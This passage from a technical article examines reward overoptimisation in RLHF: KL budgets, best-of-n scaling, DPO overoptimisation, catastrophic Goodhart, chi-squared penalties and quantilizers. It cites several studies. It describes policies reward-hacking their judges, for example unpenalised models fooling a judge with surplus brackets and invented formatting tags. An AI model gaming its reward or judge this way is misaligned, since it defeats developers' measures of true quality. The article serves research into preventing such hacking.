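The constants α and β are fitted to the curves, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated less well or needed an extra constant.

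Better judges allowed more optimisation. The fitted β fell smoothly as the judge grew. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter policy instead, it gained less but peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that a budget depends more on the judge than on the policy's size. But two policy sizes are weak evidence, and in Wang's experiment hacking began at quite different KL values in the two policies.

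The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), which is a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), and the gain there is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates.

| KL divergence | Candidates | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 nats | 12 | 0.94 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 |
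| 9 nats | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 14.1 nats | 3.5 million | 0.94 |

The curve is flat near the top, so a cautious budget sacrifices little. Twelve candidates give three quarters of the largest possible gain, and 147 give 96%. Getting the remaining 4% would take more than nine times as many candidates and leave no margin if the estimate of the peak turned out too high.

A developer can estimate the peak without reaching it. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives α − βd, a straight line. Suppose the external referent shows a gain of 0.8 at 1 nat and 1.2 at 4 nats. The values of d are 1 and 2, so the ratios of gain to d are 0.8 and 0.6, and the line through them gives α = 1 and β = 0.2. But with only two measurements, a small error can move the estimate a lot. If the second gain had been measured as 1.1, the estimated peak would have been at 4.4 nats instead of 6.25. If the measurements use the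 monitoring set, each one also uses up some of it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The gain therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2), where it equals βd. The exponential makes the peak's location very sensitive to the constants. With α = 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats if β is 0.5 and at 20 nats if β is 0.4. With the constants from the best-of-n example it would be at almost 3,000 nats, so constants from one method can't be used for the other. A best-of-n budget can't be reused either, because reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same improvement.

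### Does the penalty do more than stop a run early?

Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in most of their experiments, then tested several penalty strengths with a policy and judge of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, the KL levelled off instead of continuing to grow, but the gold score at any given KL was about the same as without one. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping.

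The penalty raised the judge's proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A higher proxy score at the same KL is therefore not evidence that a penalised run is better. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. PPO's limits on each update also slow the growth of KL. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

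Newer experiments found a larger benefit from the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to follow instructions, using reward models as judges and stopping runs early. A 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. The penalty also improved the results of 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, by 4 and 6 percentage points. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have added little to runs that already stopped early.

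These results don't overturn the earlier finding. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, whereas runs without a penalty had no strength to tune. They also chose the stopping point by the win rate during training, which may not have been the best point for either kind of run. They compared finished policies rather than policies at equal KL. For a developer, the safer conclusion is that a penalty can help but does not replace measuring quality during the run.

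### Training without a separate judge

Some methods train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. They rearrange the solution derived above to give r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, so any policy implies a score for every output. Two answers to the same prompt have the same β log Z, which cancels when their scores are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore adjusts the policy until its implied scores agree with the recorded preferences.

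Overoptimisation can occur even when there is no judge to query during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the share of comparisons the trained models won rose with KL and then fell. Runs with loose KL limits often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

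The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the smallest models reached much higher KL values and deteriorated almost immediately. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these results support a rise and fall with √KL but do not favour either formula. GPT-4 was the only measure of quality, so the curves include any bias in its judgements.

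Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the many outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely, even if both have almost no probability and the policy nearly always gives C, which nobody has assessed. In their experiments, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores predicted the win rate well. A developer using these methods still needs outside measurements of quality at several KL values.

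The models still relied on superficial features under a tight KL budget. At lower KL, answer length explained more of the change in an answer's probability, particularly in small models. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation.

### How much KL the judge's data can support

A judge trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the budget, the attainable gain in true quality grows as

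√min(log M, K)

so either a lack of data or a lack of budget can hold it back. In their model, the true quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the outputs suits any given prompt. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing their quality or which prompt will come up. Then no policy can gain more than

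σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

The budget part of the proof starts from a base policy that chooses outputs without knowing their quality. By a standard inequality, moving K nats from this policy raises expected quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain in proxy score for normally distributed scores has the same formula, with the judge's score in place of true quality.

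The part of the bound about data comes from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and the data give no information about the quality of any others, so choosing an output that nobody compared gains nothing on average. The most the policy can do is pick the best of the compared outputs that suit the prompt, and there are at most about 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of N normal draws is no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is why the bound contains log M.

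Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) outputs, which ranks those outputs completely. The policy then takes a random subset of the suitable ones, with about e^K members if that many are available, and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is at least about 1/√2 of the upper bound. The gain grows at the same rate when the comparisons contain random errors, though more data may be needed before it does.

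The practical rule is to raise the KL budget by as much as log M increases. Since log 10 is about 2.3, ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates. If quality peaked at 6 nats with a judge trained on 20,000 comparisons, a developer with 200,000 comparisons might look for the new peak near 8.3 nats.

Quality improves much more slowly than the amount of data grows. If p is 0.01, the upper bound is 3.3 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 for 100,000. The rule is also optimistic, because it follows the upper bound. The gain guaranteed by the paper's construction depends on the logarithm of √M, which grows by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in M. Since p is unknown in practice, the theory can help adjust a budget that already works but can't set the first one.

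To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers from a fixed policy for each of 128 new prompts, then found the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach. They repeated this with a method that reweights the answers by exp(score/β), as in the exact solution to the penalised problem.

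A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain with noise-free labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Lines in M and √M fitted far worse. A line in log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest judge with noisy labels. The curves for log M and √log M have almost the same shape over this range of data, so the experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than it supports the square root.

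The experiment tested the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurred, so the 2.3-nat rule still rests on theory. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, and they used no human preferences. They also enlarged the judge's training data by adding prompts, which made it more varied.

Their upper bound levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), whereas the curves measured by Gao and colleagues fall. The two are compatible because the bound describes the best possible policy, which need not use its whole budget. The matching construction also assumes an ideal judge, whose score for each output is its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising further against such a judge may achieve nothing, but it does no harm on average. A real judge can give high scores to outputs unlike any in its training data, and a policy that keeps moving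 towards them gets worse. The levelling-off point therefore does not guarantee that a larger budget is safe.

### Current practice

Whether recipes from 2025 and 2026 use a KL penalty depends mainly on how much their developers trust the reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as maths problems with a known answer. The penalty slows training and is less needed when an exact checker scores the answers. The Kimi team kept it to stabilise training, and DeepSeek-V3's version of GRPO also includes one.

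Smaller projects often keep the penalty too. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with scientific peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 and a frozen reference model, explicitly to prevent overoptimisation. *Target Policy Optimization* keeps the penalty for stability, because GRPO collapsed without it on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from outputs of its older versions. Their runs became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either of the two sound ways of applying one.

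Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the KL budget should depend on the type of reward. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Wang also used. The reward came from either a rule-based check or a 1.5-billion-parameter language-model judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

| Reward | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
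|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely affected the larger one. With the language-model judge, it prevented a collapse in the larger model, which solved 37.5% of the problems before training but only 1.9% after training without the penalty. Unpenalised policies learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The figures for the larger model appear to come from single runs, but the difference of more than 50 points between training with and without the penalty is unlikely to be chance. It would therefore be a mistake to drop the penalty because large laboratories have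 done so when the reward comes from a fallible judge.

The researchers propose gradient regularisation as an alternative. It penalises steep gradients, which steers training away from policies whose score would change sharply after a small change in the weights. They argue that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks of this kind. The method did best in every row of the table, but it puts no limit on KL, and the researchers acknowledge that it could favour a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong.

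Other recipes keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference from the base policy to the current policy. This prevents the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward and stops progress. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models also improved substantially, and the fourth stayed about the same.

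Resets let the policy move further in total. Each period of training, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/β) again. After i periods the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(i · score/β), as if the developer had trained once with a penalty of β/i. With normally distributed scores, the KL from the original base policy grows with the square of i, so three periods that each move the policy 2 nats from where it started that period leave it 18 nats from the base policy. In the experiments, a weaker penalty without resets did not match the results achieved with resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how resets change the course of training, which the formula for the optimum does not capture.

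Unlike retraining the judge on fresh labels, a reset gives it no new information. Gao and colleagues estimated that, in reinforcement learning, splitting a run into k equal stages and retraining the judge at each could increase the final gain by βd log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the stages' distances add up to d, neither of which they tested. With resets alone, the same judge scores outputs further and further from the ones it learned from, while the KL in the training log returns to zero at each reset. A developer who wants a budget to hold across resets has to keep a copy of the original base policy and measure KL from it throughout.

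## What a KL cap misses and what stricter caps guarantee

If the judge's errors are bounded, a KL cap limits how far the gap between proxy score and true quality can grow. Suppose the error on any output (its proxy score minus its true quality) always lies in a range of width M. For a policy K nats from the base policy, Wahi gives the bound

|gap(π) − gap(π₀)| ≤ M · √(K/2)

The proof uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. Moving from one distribution to the other changes the average of a quantity by at most its range times this distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(K/2).

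If proxy score and true quality both run from 0 to 1, the error can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so M is 2 and the bound is √(2K). If the gap starts at zero, the bound limits it to 0.14 at 0.01 nats, 0.45 at 0.1 nats and 1 at 0.5 nats. The gap can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound adds no information beyond 0.5 nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require a KL cap of 0.005 nats. In Wang's experiments, the policies had moved at least 5 nats by the time hacking began.

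A smaller KL doesn't imply a smaller gap either. Wahi gives an example with three worthless outputs that the base policy is equally likely to produce. The judge correctly scores two of them 0 but scores the third 1, so the base policy has a gap of 0.33. One policy lowers the overrated output's probability to 0.15, which gives it a gap of 0.15 at 0.28 nats from the base policy. Another raises it to 0.40, which gives it a gap of 0.40 at only 0.013 nats. The policy nearer the base has the larger gap because it moved towards the judge's mistake. An optimiser following the judge's score would also move towards the mistake, so the example is mainly a warning against ranking different runs or methods by their KL.

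### Why rare exploits cost little KL

Suppose one in a million of the base policy's outputs exploits a flaw in the judge. Optimisation raises this to one in ten and scales down everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.1 · log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999999) = 1.151 − 0.095 = 1.06 nats

The exploit has become 100,000 times more probable, but KL counts only the logarithm of that ratio, 11.5, and gives it a weight of 0.1. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

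χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

The exploit contributes 0.1²/0.000001 to this sum, so the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

Raising the exploit to half of all outputs would require a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, and raising it to all of them would require log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

An optimiser won't necessarily use an exploit that its KL budget permits. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Suppose the exploit scores 1 and every other output scores 0.5. With β at 0.1, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of 148 and it makes up about 0.015% of outputs. With β at 0.04, the factor is about 268,000 and the exploit makes up 21%. A developer who checked a few hundred outputs with β at 0.1 would probably see no sign of the problem.

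### Catastrophic Goodhart

When scores have no upper limit, a very rare exploit can dominate the average score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL cap, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the cap.

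The proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t from p to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, and the resulting KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p). For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. It doesn't shrink for an exponential tail, because log(1/p) then grows in proportion to t.

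Suppose the base policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, for every t ≥ 1. The outputs that score above t then have an average score of 1.5t.

| Scores above | Probability before | Probability after | Added to average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 100 million | 150 | 0.0000005 nats |

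A small KL divergence can move average true quality only slightly if quality is light-tailed. For normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, the inequality that Aouad and colleagues used limits the gain to √(2K). In the middle row of the table, that limit is 0.07, while the proxy score rises by 15.

The theorem also requires the score to depend only on the finished text, which is usual when a judge grades a language model's answers. It doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of quality. But it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think score and KL are more likely to both keep growing. If they do, quality may grow too.

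They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on KL. A policy at the cap can still raise its average score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by giving up quality elsewhere. They therefore expect quality to end up close to the base policy's. They argue this from a toy model and did not prove it.

If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. The exact solution to the penalised problem weights outputs by exp(score/β). When the score is quality plus error, this weight is exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). Because the errors are independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so quality improves as much as if the judge measured it perfectly.

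### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences were heavy-tailed.

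Sampling gives little evidence about extreme scores, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains for very little divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

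If those models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors depend on the quality of the output. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to outputs within one standard deviation of average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A mediocre output can score 10 with an error of 4.5 standard deviations, while an output that deserves a 10 must be ten standard deviations above average in quality. Almost every output that scores 10 is therefore a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality of the top-scoring outputs as 0. The correct limit appears to be 1, the top of the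 noisy range, but either way quality levels off as the score rises.

### When scores are bounded

Many judges give bounded scores, such as marks out of 10 or a probability between 0 and 1. An exploit that makes up 1% of outputs can then raise the average score by at most 1% of the scale, so the average can't rise without limit at almost no KL. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

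A bounded score limits the damage from each output that exploits the judge, but it doesn't stop such outputs from becoming common. A model can stay within a KL cap of several nats and still often produce an exploit that was originally one in a million.

Clipping an unbounded score to a fixed range can cause its own errors if true quality is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit. If the reward is clipped, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

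### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare exploits more heavily than KL does, and capping it also gives a guarantee about true quality. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume a judge whose scores have a positive correlation r with true quality on the base policy's behaviour. They call optimisation "reward hacking" when it leaves true quality below the base policy's.

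To derive the guarantee, shift and rescale both measures so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy score P is then rT + E, where T is true quality and E is an error with variance 1 − r² that is uncorrelated with T. Moving to policy π changes the average of E by the base policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1) · E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, which are √χ² and √(1 − r²). Subtracting this worst case from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives

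quality gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, quality must have improved, whatever the shape of the error's tail, so long as its variance is finite.

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6. The policy that raised a rare exploit to one in ten had a chi-squared divergence of 10,000, so its proxy score would have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement.

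The guarantee also disappears quickly when optimisation is harmless. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and optimisation shifts them all up by one standard deviation. This gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1.72, and the formula guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.27. A shift of two standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 54, and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Yet if quality and score were jointly normal, quality would have risen by 1.6 standard deviations. A developer who insisted on a guaranteed gain would have to give up most of that improvement.

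Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on four realistic tasks and a small grid-world game. In one, a policy controlled insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Another, a chat task, used a large gold model and a smaller judge, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

They applied each penalty in two versions, one comparing the policies' choices of action in each state and the other comparing their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

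| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
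| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty was far better than none. In the insulin task, basing the penalty on occupancy instead of actions mattered much more than using chi-squared instead of KL. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

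For a single chat answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so this advantage disappears. The chi-squared penalty beat KL there by 0.13, but the standard deviations across runs were 0.07 and 0.27, so the evidence of a difference is weak. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward. Chi-squared penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more to a developer who can't tune against true quality.

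### Chi-squared penalties without a separate judge

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. DPO's implied score uses the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀. Their method, χPO, adds the ratio itself to that logarithm, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together.

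This small change greatly limits how much more probable any one output can become. Suppose β is 0.1, an exploit scores one point more than everything else, and training has found the best policy for those scores. Under a KL penalty, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of 22,000, so an exploit that started at one in a million makes up about 2% of outputs. Under χPO's penalty, it becomes about nine times more probable and stays below one in 100,000. But χPO's penalty would limit an excellent answer with the same score advantage just as much.

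The guarantee for χPO depends on a policy's coverage, C, which is the policy's average probability ratio and equals 1 + χ². If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the base policy's outputs, its average error on another policy's outputs is at most 0.1 · √C. This bound is 0.2 when C is 4 and about 10 for the policy with the rare exploit. Huang and colleagues proved that χPO's shortfall against any policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage and n is the number of recorded comparisons. DPO's shortfall can instead depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when the data cover a good policy well.

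The proof assumes that the model can represent the best penalised policy, that the implied scores are bounded, and that people's preferences follow a standard statistical model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With a range of 5 points, one factor alone is about 22,000, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect. The best β depends on the coverage of a policy nobody has found yet, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They also define chi-squared divergence with an extra factor of one half, so a coefficient from their paper needs adjusting before it is used in the formula above.

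### Quantilizers

A more direct approach is to cap the probability ratio of every output. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). In the announcement's example of what can go wrong without such a limit, an agent trying to make money on the stock market accidentally causes a crash.

A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q at 0.01, it picks from the top 1%, so each of those outputs becomes 100 times more probable and the rest get probability zero. Ignoring ties at the cut-off, no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q.

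The limit on harm follows in one line. Let h(y) be the harm from output y, which can be zero but not negative. Then

Σ π(y) · h(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) · h(y) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(y) · h(y)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, how to measure it, or whether it correlates with the judge's score.

The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy score of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy raised some output's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, that output might be the only harmful one, and the guarantee would fail. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore stay within the ratio cap, and a policy within the cap scores highest by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring outputs to the limit.

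At q = 0.01, the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit can't exceed one in 10,000. This holds even though the quantilizer has a much larger KL divergence from the base policy than the policy that raised the exploit's probability to one in ten.

| Policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Largest ratio | Exploit's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit raised to one in ten | 1.06 nats | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
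| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 99 | 100 | At most 1 in 10,000 |

A KL cap of 2 nats would accept the first policy and reject the second.

For normally distributed scores, the quantilizer in the table raises the average proxy score by 2.67 standard deviations. The best policy at the same KL divergence would raise it by 3.03, so the ratio cap loses about an eighth of the possible gain. Reducing q brings slowly diminishing returns. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gain from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations, but multiplies the limit on harm by ten.

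*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a lower bound on a quantilizer's true quality. If the judge never underestimates quality and overestimates the quality of the base policy's outputs by k on average, the quantilizer's average true quality is at least its average score from the judge minus k/q. If scores run from 0 to 1 and k is 0.02, then k/q is 0.2 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 it is 2, so the bound is below 0 and guarantees nothing.

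Underestimates weaken the guarantee because they can offset large overestimates in the base policy's average. If the judge can underestimate by up to c, Carey's bound subtracts a further c(1 − q)/q. When c and q are both 0.1, this term is 0.9, nearly the whole scale. If underestimates have no limit, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee. The limit on expected harm holds in all these cases, but it doesn't ensure that the gains outweigh the harm.

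Carey then compared quantilizers with ordinary reinforcement learning and plain imitation on three simulated games with flawed rewards. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

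One of those two was video pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The theorem applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, but Carey trained networks to approximate that sampling from limited data. The pinball data had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% would be about four games. These experiments support quantilizing over unrestricted optimisation, but they don't show that quantilizing reliably improves on the base policy.

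### Long outputs and poor base policies

All the stricter caps depend on the probability ratio of the whole output, which can be very large for long text. If each token in a 500-token answer becomes 2% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times more probable. A change of tone could cause this without exploiting the judge, and a ratio cap of 100 would forbid it.

Capping each token separately, rather than the whole output, removes the protection. If each token's probability can at most double, the probability of a twenty-token output can grow by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million exploit nearly certain. The same compounding affects an agent that quantilizes each of its decisions separately. Harm may come from a combination of individually ordinary steps, so the cap has to cover the whole task.

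Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate because rare outputs can dominate it. Suppose training raises the exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds about 1 to the divergence, but a sample of 500 outputs taken after training has a 61% chance of containing no exploit and would then miss the whole contribution. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio for occupancy measures from the output of a second network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their guarantee applies to the true divergence, so errors in that network weaken the guarantee. Their formula for the penalty also requires the correlation r, which a developer has to estimate by comparing the judge with an external referent on the base policy's outputs.

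A quantilizer enforces the cap by construction, so there is no need to estimate the divergence. It must draw enough base-policy samples to find the top fraction, which at q = 0.01 means about a hundred samples for each one it keeps.

Like a KL cap, the stricter caps do little when the base policy already exploits the judge often. In one of Wang's pairings, the policy started with 33% accuracy and the judge accepted 26.5% of its wrong answers, so accepted wrong answers made up about 18% of all outputs. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could raise this share to as much as 36%, and one with q = 0.1 has no useful limit. A ratio cap is therefore worth relying on only if the base policy's share of wrongly accepted outputs is much smaller than q.

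## Limiting candidates, refinement rounds and training steps

KL budgets and ratio caps require a developer to work with probabilities. It is often easier to limit the number of best-of-n candidates, revision rounds or training steps. Of these three limits, only the one on candidates also firmly bounds how far the policy can move from the base policy.

### Candidates

Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's probability under the base policy. Capping n therefore limits how much more likely any output can become to a factor of n, as a quantilizer with q = 1/n does. It also limits expected harm to n times the base policy's, and KL divergence from the base policy to log n − (n−1)/n. If the base policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, best-of-10 returns it with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

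The cap is less effective against exploits that the base policy produces more often. Wahi's toy model has only five possible outputs, so it can be worked through exactly.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge scores A, B and C almost correctly but badly overrates D and E. Best-of-n returns C when at least one draw is C and none is D or E. With ten candidates, the probability of drawing no D or E is 0.96¹⁰, or 0.665, and the probability of drawing only A and B is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. The difference, 0.557, is the probability that C wins. The same calculation for the other outputs gives the averages.

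| Candidates | Proxy score | True quality | Winner is C | Winner is D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 56% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 29% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% | 100% |

At first, extra candidates mostly replace A and B with C. Later they replace C with D and E. True quality peaks at eight candidates and is below the base policy's from 87 onwards. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

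Output E wins whenever it appears among the n candidates, so its share of the winners is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. An exploit like this makes up half of the winners once n reaches about 0.7 divided by its base probability. For E, that is 139 candidates. If an audit of the judge finds that one output in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top score, best-of-10 will return such an output about 1% of the time and best-of-700 about half the time.

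### Choosing n from quality data

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. HedgeTune, their method for choosing n, needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true-quality score. The developer collects this sample once, for example with a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every output.

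HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the base policy's outputs. The winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so a single sample is enough to estimate the average quality of the winner for every n. The method then finds the n at which this average stops rising, where

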